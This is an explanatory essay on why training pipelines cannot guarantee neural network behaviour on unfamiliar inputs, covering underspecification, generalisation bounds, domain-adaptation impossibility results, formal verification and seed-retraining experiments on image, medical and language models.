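# Why a training method cannot guarantee how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, and what verifying each trained model can add

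## Trained models, held-out tests and formal proofs

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program usually sets the weights, adjusting them repeatedly until the function's outputs match a collection of examples, such as photographs with their correct labels or medical records with the outcomes that followed. Developers then test the finished network on examples that they kept out of training. If it does well on those, they have good reason to expect it to do well on other examples of the same kind. The test does not establish how the network will behave on different kinds of input, and a guarantee about those inputs would need some other basis.

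A very small case shows the parts. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, sets side by side two networks that take two numbers and return one. Both have three internal units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative, and the network returns a weighted sum of the three results, plus a constant. Network A has weights under which it computes

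max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂, 0) − max(−x₂, 0),

which always equals the larger of the two inputs. Network B has the same layout and different weights:

0.24·max(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂, 0) + 0.84·max(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂, 0) + 0.97·max(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂, 0) + 0.07.

Network B returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, all close to A's outputs. For −5 and −3, however, all three units output zero, and B returns 0.07, although the larger number is −3. Within a given layout, or architecture, the weights determine which function the network computes, and in practice training sets the weights.

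### How a pipeline arrives at one model

A training pipeline is the whole procedure for producing a model: the data, the architecture, the training algorithm and its settings, and any selection by test score. Each run produces one trained model, a particular network with fixed weights.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give the standard description. Engineers choose a class of functions F, for instance all networks of one architecture. They treat the source of their examples as a probability distribution P, the training distribution. A loss function ℓ scores how far a prediction f(x) lies from the correct answer y, and the aim is to find an f in F with a low average loss, or risk:

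R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, because only samples from P are available. Training instead reduces the error on those samples, usually in small steps. Each step computes the error on a handful of examples and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in a random order. The random seed is the number that fixes both, so two runs with different seeds start from different weights and go through the same data in a different order. The seed carries no information about the task, so nobody has a reason to prefer seed 17 to seed 18. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, count even the hardware among the arbitrary choices that can influence which model training produces.

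After training, a held-out test estimates R(f) by measuring the model's error on a random sample of examples from P that were not used in training. D'Amour and colleagues describe a good score as a kind of contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from P. Because the score is an average, it can be good even when the model handles a group of cases badly. The contract also does not cover out-of-distribution inputs, the kinds that P produces rarely or never.

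### Underspecification

Many functions in F may have nearly the same low risk. D'Amour and colleagues call this set of near-equally good predictors F*, and they call a pipeline underspecified when it could return many of them. If the pipeline is sensitive only to performance on P, which member of F* it returns is arbitrary. This causes trouble only when the members behave differently elsewhere.

Training a model is like solving an equation with two unknowns, such as x + y = 10. The pairs (3, 7), (5, 5) and (−90, 100) all solve it, and which pair a program returns may depend on where its search began. If someone later needs the value of x − y, the three pairs give −4, 0 and −190, and the original equation gives no basis for choosing among them.

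D'Amour and colleagues show the same thing in a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average time they remain infectious. Early case counts determine only this growth rate, so there are again two unknowns and one equation. For example, a growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both an infectious period of 2 days with β = 0.7 and a period of 20 days with β = 0.25. In the first case, the model predicts a peak of about 5 per cent of the population infected at once; in the second, about 48 per cent.

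In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, the starting value of D determined which pair the fitting procedure returned. Two pairs that fitted the early data identically could predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. The simulated data came from the same model they were fitting, so a wrong model cannot explain the discrepancy. More case counts from the same early weeks would not have helped. Epidemiologists address this problem with evidence other than case counts, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus and surveys of how often people meet.

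Underspecification is easy to confuse with a more familiar failure, in which a model must learn the wrong thing to get the best score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted the label in that data, so any model with the best possible score would have to use it, and every retrained copy would probably share the defect. When a pipeline is underspecified, a model with the desired behaviour may well be among the best scorers, but the score does not distinguish it from the others. To tell the two cases apart, one can retrain the model with a different random seed and run a stress test on each copy, using inputs chosen to probe a behaviour that the held-out test does not measure. If the copies score alike on held-out data but differ on the stress test,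 the pipeline does not determine that behaviour.

### The contrast with ordinary software

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces proofs about computer programs to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials always terminates and gives the right answer. Turing had a mathematical definition of the factorial to check the program against. Each instruction had also been written for a purpose, so he could prove a small lemma about each one and combine the lemmas into a proof of the whole program.

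Most tasks that people give to neural networks have no mathematical definition. Nobody can state mathematically what makes a picture show a cat, or what makes a Hindi sentence a correct translation of an English one. Bollig remarks that if we could write such a definition down, we probably would not need the network. Networks also lack program text written for a purpose. A network's weights are precise instructions that a computer follows step by step, but no programmer chose any of them to do a particular job. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) reports the common view that networks are programs that emerge from data "without direct human guidance on how to perform the computation". Engineers write the training pipeline, which specifies the learning procedure but leaves open what the network learns.

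Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, compare machine learning with aircraft software, where certification requires a predictable and traceable development process. They point out that training is highly non-deterministic and that the resulting models come only with probabilistic guarantees tied to the training data. One of the aviation tools they describe is CompCert, a compiler, which translates a programmer's source code into machine instructions. Its developers proved, with the help of a computer, that the translated program behaves as the source code prescribes, provided that the source contains no operations whose effect the programming language leaves undefined. The proof covers every such program that CompCert compiles. A training pipeline also turns human input into a working program, but its input consists of examples and includes no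 full statement of the intended behaviour that a translation could preserve.

### Specifications, verifiers and counterexamples

One can still state narrower requirements without a definition of "cat". A specification is a formal statement with two parts, which Albarghouthi calls the precondition and the postcondition. The precondition defines a set of inputs, and the postcondition states what the output must satisfy for all of them. One of his examples starts from a picture c of a handwritten digit, with 784 pixels whose brightness ranges from 0 to 1. The precondition admits every picture in which each pixel differs from its counterpart in c by at most 0.1. The postcondition requires the network to give all those pictures the same label as c. The example requires robustness, which means that small changes to the input should not change the answer. Researchers have studied robustness more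 than any other property. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that a network cannot learn it from data alone, because it concerns pictures that are not in any data set.

A verifier is a program that takes a trained model and a specification and tries either to prove that the model meets the specification or to find a counterexample, an input on which the model violates it. Albarghouthi gives the example of a function that adds 1 to its input, with the specification that whenever the input is at most 0.1, the output is at most 1. The input 0.1 gives 1.1, and this one counterexample shows that the function does not meet the specification. Testing random inputs between −10 and 0.1 would find a violation only about once in a hundred attempts, and a run of passes would prove nothing about the untested inputs.

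Network B is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose the specification is that if both inputs are between 0 and 1, the output must be within 0.15 of the larger one. B meets this specification because its largest error on those inputs is about 0.148, at the inputs 1 and 0. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, most of which will never be tested. Without the precondition, B fails the requirement, for example at the inputs −5 and −3. Network A satisfies the requirement for all pairs of numbers, so it is a whole-domain property of A.

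So the choice of precondition matters a great deal, and people have to make it. Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think that specification is harder than verification, because it requires asking the right questions. Making every precondition as wide as possible does not solve the problem, since most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise. Cordeiro and colleagues go further and see no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs that the network should never meet in normal operation. They concede that there is usually no precise definition of the inputs it will meet. A precondition can also leave out meaningful inputs that nobody thought to include.

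A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove every true property of the kind it handles. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses slightly stricter definitions, under which a sound verifier also reports only genuine counterexamples, and a complete one reaches a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Soundness matters more for guarantees, because users of an unsound verifier cannot trust that a property it declares proved is true. An incomplete verifier may fail to confirm a true property or raise a false alarm about it, which wastes its users' time.

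Urban and Miné therefore require all formal methods to be sound but accept that completeness may have to be given up. Rice's theorem implies that no tool can decide automatically, for every possible program, whether it is correct. Networks built from units like those of A and B are easier in this respect than programs in general. Bollig shows how to translate questions about them into linear real arithmetic, a logic in which an algorithm can always determine whether a statement is true, though for large networks it can take too long to be practical.

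### Default and per-model guarantees

Some guarantees, called default guarantees, hold for every model that a pipeline can return, so nobody has to examine the individual model. For example, many classifiers end in a softmax step, which replaces each raw score xᵢ with exp(xᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(xⱼ) over all the classes. The results are positive and add up to one for any weights and any input. This design guarantees only that the results have the form of probabilities, and they may still be badly wrong.

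A per-model guarantee, such as the bound of 0.15 for network B, comes from examining one trained model and holds only for that model. Another network with the same architecture, or one trained by the same pipeline with a new seed, must be checked separately. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents the new version of a widely used language for writing specifications. A specification declares what inputs and outputs the network must have, but does not name a particular model. The network is stored in a separate file, so one specification can be used to check any number of retrained models, each of which needs its own verdict. This separation also allows the verifier to work on the file that the developer deploys, rather than a re-encoded copy that might differ from it.

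The thesis is that a good fit to data, however high the held-out score, does not by itself guarantee anything about a model's behaviour beyond the training distribution. If that is right, a guarantee has to come from the model's design, as with softmax, or from a proof about the particular trained model. A theorem that derived good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from low held-out error alone would refute the thesis. Experiments in which retrained copies always agreed on such inputs could not strictly refute it, but they would make it much less important in practice.

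## Mathematical arguments: what good test performance implies and where it stops

Low held-out error alone cannot guarantee good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, as a few lines of algebra show. For familiar inputs, a theorem does provide this guarantee, and it needs few assumptions.

### What a held-out test proves

Suppose that a classifier gets a share R̂ of n test examples wrong, and that its error rate over the whole training distribution P is R. The two numbers will differ somewhat, because the test examples are a random sample and may happen to be easy ones. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits the probability of a large difference:

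Pr(R − R̂ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

For 95 per cent confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives t = √(ln 20 / 2n). With 10,000 test examples, t = √(2.996 / 20,000), or about 0.012. So if a classifier makes 300 mistakes on 10,000 examples, a measured error of 3 per cent, its true error is at most about 4.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This confidence level means that if a developer repeated the test on many fresh samples of the same size, the measured error would fall more than 1.2 percentage points below the true error in at most one sample out of twenty.

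The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many examples. It is wider than necessary when mistakes are rare, because the inequality has to hold for every possible error rate. Calculating directly with the binomial distribution gives an upper limit of about 3.3 per cent for the same classifier.

The inequality requires independent test examples from P and a loss with a known upper limit (here each example counts as 0 or 1). It also requires the developer to choose the model before seeing the test results. If the developer scores 1,000 models on one test set and keeps the best, some will probably have scored well by chance, and a margin that covers all 1,000 at once is about 2.2 points instead of 1.2. When these requirements are met, the inequality holds for a network of any size, trained by any method.

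### A bound that covers the whole pipeline

Learning theory also offers bounds that need no separate test set. *A second look at the theory of generalization* gives a standard one. For a class of classifiers and n training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂ₙ(h) + √((8/n)·(ln m(2n) + ln(4/δ))) for every h in the class simultaneously.

Here R̂ₙ(h) is the error of h on the training examples, and m(2n) is the largest number of ways members of the class can label 2n inputs. The probability is over the draw of the training data. Since the inequality holds for all members of the class at once, it holds for whichever one the training algorithm returns, for any seed.

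This generality makes the margin much wider. Threshold rules on a line, which answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 from there on, can label 2n points in at most 2n + 1 ways, so with 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05 the margin is about 10.7 percentage points. For a class flexible enough to label any 2n points in every way, the margin exceeds 300 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound is true but useless. Networks with far more weights than training examples often have this flexibility or come close to it.

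A held-out test, like a proof about a model, examines one trained model, so its result is a kind of per-model guarantee, though a probabilistic one about average performance. The learning-theory bound, when it is tight enough to be useful, is a default guarantee. Good performance on P can therefore come with a guarantee, sometimes a default one, and the thesis is only that this guarantee does not extend to inputs outside P.

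### When deployment differs from training

Both bounds assume that the examples that produced the score and the future examples it applies to come from the same distribution P. Shai Ben-David (2012) points out in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that most statistical learning guarantees rest on this assumption. Suppose instead that inputs after deployment come from a different distribution Q, but the right answer to each input stays the same. Researchers call this covariate shift.

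Suppose also that deployment produces no kind of input more than w times as often as training did. Formally, Q(S) ≤ w·P(S) for every set of inputs S. The inputs on which a classifier errs are one such set, so

error under Q ≤ w × error under P.

No stronger guarantee holds in general. Suppose a region makes up 0.5 per cent of training inputs and 20 per cent of deployment inputs, so that w is at least 40. A classifier that is wrong on the whole region and right everywhere else has a held-out error of 0.5 per cent and a deployment error of 20 per cent. About 50 of 10,000 held-out examples would come from the region. A developer who scored those 50 separately would see that the classifier got all of them wrong, but the overall accuracy of 99.5 per cent looks excellent.

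When the region is rarer, even a perfect test score does not rule out failure in deployment. If the region makes up 0.01 per cent of training inputs, a test of 10,000 examples has a 37 per cent chance of containing none from it. The classifier can then make no mistakes on the test, but if the region makes up a fifth of deployment inputs, it will fail on that fifth.

When the region has zero probability in training, no finite w exists and the bound no longer applies. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift (2018)* excludes this case by assumption because, without further assumptions, training provides no useful information about inputs it never covers. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation (2017)* covers it with a separate term in the bound for deployment inputs that the training distribution cannot produce. The term is small if there are few such inputs, and zero if training and deployment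 can produce exactly the same inputs.

Real training data may often fail to cover deployment, even thinly. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations (2019)*, this is typical of the high-dimensional problems to which people now apply machine learning. For example, a photograph has thousands of pixels, and a change of camera may give every picture some property that no training picture had. A common correction for covariate shift weights each training example by how much more often it occurs in deployment, but this cannot work where training does not cover deployment.

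An additive bound can be useful even when w is infinite. Tian (2024), in a set of lecture slides, gives a version based on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set. If the right answers are unchanged, a classifier's error rises by at most this distance. Suppose that 99 per cent of deployment inputs come from P and the remaining 1 per cent are of a kind never seen before. Then w is infinite, but the overall error can rise by at most one percentage point. This guarantee may be enough for a developer who cares only about the average error, but it allows the classifier to be wrong on every one of the new inputs.

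### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

The bounds so far concern a fixed classifier. A better training method might reduce the error on new inputs, especially if it had access to them in advance. Research on domain adaptation studies this situation, where training data come from a source distribution and the aim is a low error on a different target distribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) considers a learner that receives any number of labelled examples from the source and any number of unlabelled inputs from the target. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, its error on the target is close to that of the best classifier in some class H.

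They considered three assumptions that might make success possible:

- **Similar inputs.** The source and target assign nearly the same probability to every set of inputs on which two members of H can disagree.
- **A shared good classifier.** Some member of H has a low error on both the source and the target.
- **Covariate shift.** The right answer to any given input is the same in both.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a shared good classifier are together sufficient for low target error, even for a method that ignores the target inputs and just minimises error on the source. Ben-David and colleagues proved that neither condition is sufficient alone, even under covariate shift. In each case, for every learning method and every number of examples, some way of labelling the inputs satisfies the assumptions and, with probability at least one half, gives the method a target error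 of at least one half, which is no better than random guessing.

A small example shows most of the proof. Twelve points lie along a line, numbered 0 to 11. The odd-numbered points are source inputs, all labeled 0, and the even-numbered points are target inputs. Because the two sets alternate, the shares of each set that fall in any interval differ by at most one sixth, and adding points makes this difference as small as one likes. In one possible world, every target point is labeled 1, and in another, every target point is labeled 0. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no point belongs to both source and target, so no label can change between them.

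The learner receives the same data in both worlds, with odd points labeled 0 and even points unlabeled. Any classifier it returns gets each even point right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates on the even points in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so at least one is one half or more. More data would not help, because it would be equally consistent with both worlds.

The same reasoning underlies the "no free lunch" results of learning theory. Suppose three inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, never occur in training. There are eight ways to label them, and any set of three answers is entirely right for one labelling, entirely wrong for another, and half right on average over all eight. If every labelling is equally likely, no learning method beats guessing on these inputs, whatever the training data.

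That condition is strong, and real tasks do not meet it. Their labels follow patterns, and neighbouring inputs usually have the same label. Ben-David and colleagues note that adaptation clearly works in practice for animals, people and machines. In their theorems, the bad labelling can also differ from method to method, so there need not be one world in which every method fails. For example, a method that always answers 0 makes no errors in one of the two worlds above. The theorems establish that success depends on some assumption about how the new inputs relate to the old ones, and that covariate shift, the most common assumption, is too weak, but they do not predict that a method will fail on real tasks.

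Of the stronger assumptions, a developer can check that the inputs are similar, because unlabelled samples from each distribution are enough to estimate similarity. But the developer can't check whether there is one classifier that does well on both distributions, because that depends on the correct answers for target inputs, which the developer doesn't have.

Ben-David and colleagues give a second pair of cases that shows how much can depend on those missing answers. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their label is 1, except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. Deployment inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Suppose the learner must use a threshold rule, which predicts 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, which gets the training inputs between 0.7 and 0.9 right and those above 0.9 wrong. A learner that gives more weight to training examples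 resembling the deployment inputs puts the cut-off at 1 instead. If the deployment labels are 1, as in training, the reweighted rule makes no mistakes and the ordinary rule is always wrong. If the deployment labels have changed to 0, the results are reversed. The learner has the same data in both cases, so it cannot tell from the data which method to use.

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) strengthened these results by showing that the problem remains hard even under very strong assumptions about how the source and target are related, and even if a small class of classifiers is assumed to contain a perfect one for the target. Guarantees are then possible, but the number of examples they require grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of those examples can be unlabelled, which makes them easier to collect, but the number of possible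 inputs is astronomical for data such as photographs.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory (2020)* restates the other result, which concerns learners that get no data from the target and must choose their model from a class fixed in advance. An ordinary training pipeline with a fixed architecture is such a learner. Even when the covariate shift assumption holds, there are pairs of tasks on which no such learner can guarantee, with probability greater than one half, an error less than one half above the best achievable, however many training examples it has.

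### Three networks that agree on the training range

In the impossibility theorems the right answers on new inputs are uncertain. Underspecification adds a separate uncertainty, about which answers the model will give, and this remains even when everyone knows the right ones. Three very small networks are enough to show it. They take one number x and use the same kind of unit as Bollig's networks, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), but are otherwise unrelated to the two that he called A and B:

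- A(x) = ReLU(x)
- B(x) = ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1)
- C(x) = ReLU(x) − 10·ReLU(x − 2)

Suppose that the task is to return x itself, and that all training inputs lie between 0 and 1. On that range the second unit of B and the second unit of C both output zero, so all three networks return exactly x. Their held-out error is zero, and it would still be zero with a billion test examples. Outside the range they separate:

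| Input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 |

These three networks belong to a large family. Every network of the form ReLU(x) + a·ReLU(x − 1) has zero error on the training range and returns 3 + 2a at x = 3, which can be any number depending on a. For an architecture that contains this family, held-out error on the training range therefore cannot by itself bound the output at 3, even when that error is zero.

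The argument does depend on the architecture. If the pipeline could return only straight lines, zero error between 0 and 1 would fix the line everywhere, and the output at 3 would have to be 3. But that guarantee would come from the design's restriction to straight lines, and the test score would only determine which line it is.

The table also shows why a stress test has to use the right inputs. A test at 1.5 distinguishes B from A but not C from A, because C differs from A only above 2. At −1, all three networks give the same wrong answer because none of them has a unit that responds to negative inputs. When a shared limitation like this makes models agree, their agreement is not evidence that they are correct.

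The additive bound from the previous discussion also fails here, for a reason that does not arise with classifiers. The bound requires a loss with an upper limit, and squared error, the usual measure for numerical predictions, has none. A rare kind of input can therefore dominate the average error. If one deployment input in a hundred is 3 and the rest lie between 0 and 1, the average squared error of B is 0.36 and that of C is 1. A larger a can make the average arbitrarily large.

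### Equal risk and different weaknesses in random-feature models

Someone chose the weights of B and C by hand to make a point. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a case in which chance chooses the weights and the training algorithm does the rest. Their random-feature model is a network with one hidden layer of N units. The weights W of the hidden layer are random and stay as they are, and training adjusts only the weights θ that combine the units' outputs:

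f(x) = θ·σ(Wx),

where σ is the function that each unit applies, such as ReLU. The inputs are random points on a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, and the right answer is a linear function of the input, β·x. Theorists use this model as a stand-in for very wide networks because they can work out its behaviour exactly as N, d and the number of training examples n all grow large in fixed proportion.

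When N exceeds n, many choices of θ fit the training data perfectly. The analysis uses the one with the smallest norm (the smallest sum of squared weights). Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training procedure, reaches this solution if θ starts at zero. Only the draw of W remains arbitrary, and it serves here as the random seed.

In the limit, the average error on the training distribution does not depend on W, so held-out scores cannot distinguish two models with independent draws of W, even though the models make different mistakes. D'Amour and colleagues measured the average squared difference between the two models' outputs and divided it by the average squared error of either model. This ratio would be 0 if the models made identical mistakes and 2 if their mistakes were uncorrelated. It is small when there are few units relative to the data, but it rises quickly as the number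 of units increases and stays fairly close to 2 over a wide range.

This difference can make a model fail when its inputs shift. The right answer is β·x, so moving an input at right angles to β does not change the answer. But a trained model's output will usually change when the input moves in some of these directions, which depend on the model's own W. If we take one model, find the direction at right angles to β in which its output changes most, and move every test input by the same small distance Δ in that direction, the average squared error rises by about (Δs)², where s is the slope of the model's output in that direction.

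In the cases that D'Amour and colleagues plotted, the targeted model's error rose to about three times its original value, and simulations in 80 dimensions matched the theory. The same displacement made very little difference to a model with an independent W, because that model's superfluous sensitivity lies mostly in other directions. The two sensitivities overlap slightly because both models learned from the same data. Every model from this pipeline has its own weak direction, which most of the others do not share, even though they have the same held-out score.

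The density-ratio bound does not help here, even though the displacement is small compared with the inputs. Training inputs lie exactly on the sphere, and almost none remain on it after the displacement. The displaced inputs therefore have probability zero under the training distribution, which makes w infinite and the total variation distance 1, its maximum.

The analysis is limited as evidence about practice because real networks train their hidden layers and few real tasks are linear. The most important limit is that the displacement was constructed from full knowledge of the model's weights, whereas a change of hospital or camera is not designed to exploit them. The result establishes that harmful small shifts exist and that they differ from model to model. Finding out how often shifts of practical interest fall along a model's weak direction requires experiments with retrained networks.

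### Does a preference for simple solutions close the gap?

A natural objection is that no sensible training run would return network B or C. Both contain a sharp bend that the data don't require, whereas A is the simplest function that fits. If training favours simple solutions, and the world is mostly simple too, then networks like B and C have little practical importance.

This is partly right. The impossibility theorems cover the worst case, and a method that prefers simple solutions will do well in worlds where simple patterns continue beyond the training data. Someone who knows that a pipeline has this preference has a reason to expect A. How widely this expectation holds depends on what the preference is and where it comes from, and we can work this out completely for the small family above.

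Suppose a pipeline trains only the number a in ReLU(x) + a·ReLU(x − 1), on inputs between 0 and 1. The second unit outputs zero on every training example, so changing a does not change the training error. Gradient descent moves a weight only if that would change the error, so it leaves a at its starting value. If a always starts at 0, every run returns A. If a starts at a random value from the standard normal distribution, 95 per cent of runs return a network whose output at 3 is between about −0.9 and 6.9. If the developer adds weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step, a drifts towards 0 and the network towards A.

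All these variants have a held-out error of zero. For the variant that starts at 0, the calculation proves that every run returns A, which is a default guarantee about inputs that never occur in training. This guarantee comes from analyzing the training procedure, not from the held-out score. For the variant with random starting values, it would have been a mistake to argue that training returns A because A is simple. A developer who knew only the architecture, the data and the score could not have told these two variants apart.

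The random-feature models are a harder case for the objection because their preference for simplicity is part of the mathematics. Each model is the smallest-norm solution that fits its data. But "smallest" is relative to the hidden units that W provides, so a different W gives a different simplest solution, with a different weak direction. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that any model selected in this way is vulnerable to some shift. Even a provable preference for simplicity may therefore not favour the behaviour that a user needs.

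The simplest function is also not always the right one. Suppose x is the dose of a drug, measured so that 1 is the largest dose in the trial, and the benefit equals x up to that point and then falls steeply as the drug becomes toxic. Network B describes this drug correctly. A pipeline that provably returns network A would therefore be wrong at x = 3, where A predicts a benefit of 3 but the drug harms the patient. A preference for simple functions guarantees correct behaviour only if we can prove that the pipeline has this preference on the inputs at issue and we also know that the right answers on those inputs follow the simple pattern.

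Without such a proof, the preference supports only a probabilistic claim. If 99 out of 100 runs of a pipeline return something close to A, a buyer of one trained model has good reason to expect A, but will be wrong one time in a hundred. The exception may have the same held-out score as the rest, so the buyer can find out which model they have only by examining it on the inputs that matter.

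## Retraining experiments: how far models from one pipeline differ

Researchers can measure how much models from a real pipeline differ by retraining with different random seeds and comparing the resulting models on a stress test. In the founding study, D'Amour and colleagues did this for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and hospital records, after confirming that the models scored similarly on held-out data.

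Some of the stress tests divided ordinary test cases into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and scored each group separately. Others altered all the inputs, for instance by blurring every photograph. The most fine-grained changed a single detail of an input, such as replacing "man" with "woman", and compared the outputs before and after.

When the copies' stress-test scores differed, D'Amour and colleagues compared that spread with the spread in held-out scores. They checked whether the held-out score predicted the stress-test score, because if it did, a developer could keep the copy with the best held-out score. They also looked for signs that the copies differed systematically and not just by luck.

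### Telling real differences from test noise

Equally good models can get different scores on the same test by luck, because each fails on different borderline cases. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, changing only the random seed. The average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart.

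Jordan then split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so almost all of their advantage was luck. Removing the noise from the limited test set reduces the standard deviation between runs from 0.15 points to about 0.03. Jordan found two cases where runs really do differ in accuracy, when training is unstable and when the test distribution differs from the training distribution.

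This work gives a rough way to judge the spread in other experiments. If a copy's mistakes on different test cases are independent, the standard deviation of its accuracy across seeds is at most √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average accuracy and n is the number of test cases. For 50,000 pictures and an average accuracy of 20 per cent, this limit is 0.18 percentage points. A much larger spread means that some copies are better than others at the whole task.

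### Images and medical scans

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned (further trained) BiT, a larger model pretrained on far more images, on ImageNet 30 times, always from the same pretrained weights. They tested all the copies on distorted versions of the ImageNet test pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

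| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On pixelated pictures, the spread in accuracy among the 50 copies of ResNet-50 is about thirteen times the most that independent mistakes could produce. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies are roughly 11 points apart on pixelated pictures and half a point apart on standard ones. Copies that did better on standard pictures did not reliably do better on distorted ones, and success with one distortion did not reliably predict success with another.

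On ObjectNet, the copies have almost the same average accuracy but often label the same picture differently. Two ResNet-50 copies disagree on 16 per cent of standard ImageNet pictures and 51 per cent of ObjectNet pictures. This comparison overstates the effect of the new settings, because ObjectNet covers only some of the ImageNet classes, and the copies already disagree on 24.5 per cent of standard pictures from those classes. Difficulty probably explains some of the remaining gap too, because copies that are wrong three times out of four can give many different wrong labels. Even so, anyone who relies on the answer for a particular picture may get a different answer from another copy.

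BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test. Its copies differed less than ResNet-50's on pixelated pictures but more than twice as much under altered contrast, so the larger model and its extra data did not remove the dependence on the seed. The copies' standard scores partly predicted their ObjectNet scores, with a rank correlation of 0.47. These figures may understate the variation between BiT models, since all 30 copies came from a single pretraining run.

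The medical experiments used models designed for clinical use. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Smaller tests give noisier results, and the new-camera test had only 287 pictures, against 3,712 in the standard test. But chance was still an unlikely explanation in a statistical test that accounted for this difference (p = 0.007).

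Two of the retinal models also differed in calibration, or how well predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of disease, but only markedly so for the new camera. Their calibration was nearly identical for every familiar one. A clinic that referred every patient above a fixed probability could therefore refer different patients depending on which of the two models it installed.

The results for ten models that identify skin conditions are less convincing. Accuracy varied more between models on some skin types than it did overall, but sampling noise could explain the variation for three of the four types examined. The p-value for the fourth was 0.03, which is weak evidence when it is the lowest of four. D'Amour and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

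### Language models that learn different shortcuts

The widest differences between copies come from a language task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the runs began with the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier added on top. On held-out sentence pairs, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

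The stress test, called HANS, contains sentence pairs that a model gets wrong if it looks for shared words and ignores grammar. That shortcut works well on the training data, where a sentence usually implies another that reuses its words. But "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, the 100 copies scored between 0.0 and 66.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The worst copy judged every swapped sentence to be implied.

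McCoy and colleagues also found that the copies' scores varied little with the seed on five of HANS's six main categories. The pipeline did not settle how the copies handled the sixth, which tests an important behaviour. In that category, the second sentence of each pair reuses words from the first in a different order but does not follow from it, and scores ranged from 5 to 55 per cent.

Later work suggests that the copies had learned separate solutions. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues sorted the 100 models by whether low-error paths connect their weights, and got essentially the same two groups as sorting by performance on the word-order pairs. The models that used grammar lay in a different low-error region of the space of possible weights from those that used the shortcut.

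D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT and varied the pretraining, the first stage in which the model learns from general text. They pretrained five copies and fine-tuned each one 20 times, giving 100 models for each task. The held-out scores for sentence implication again fell within a range of about one percentage point, and their rank correlation with the HANS scores was 0.07.

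They used the same five pretrained models to study gender stereotypes. For one task, they fine-tuned the models to rate how similar two sentences are. They then measured whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They repeated this for many other professions. A model that has not learned to associate a profession with gender should show no difference on average.

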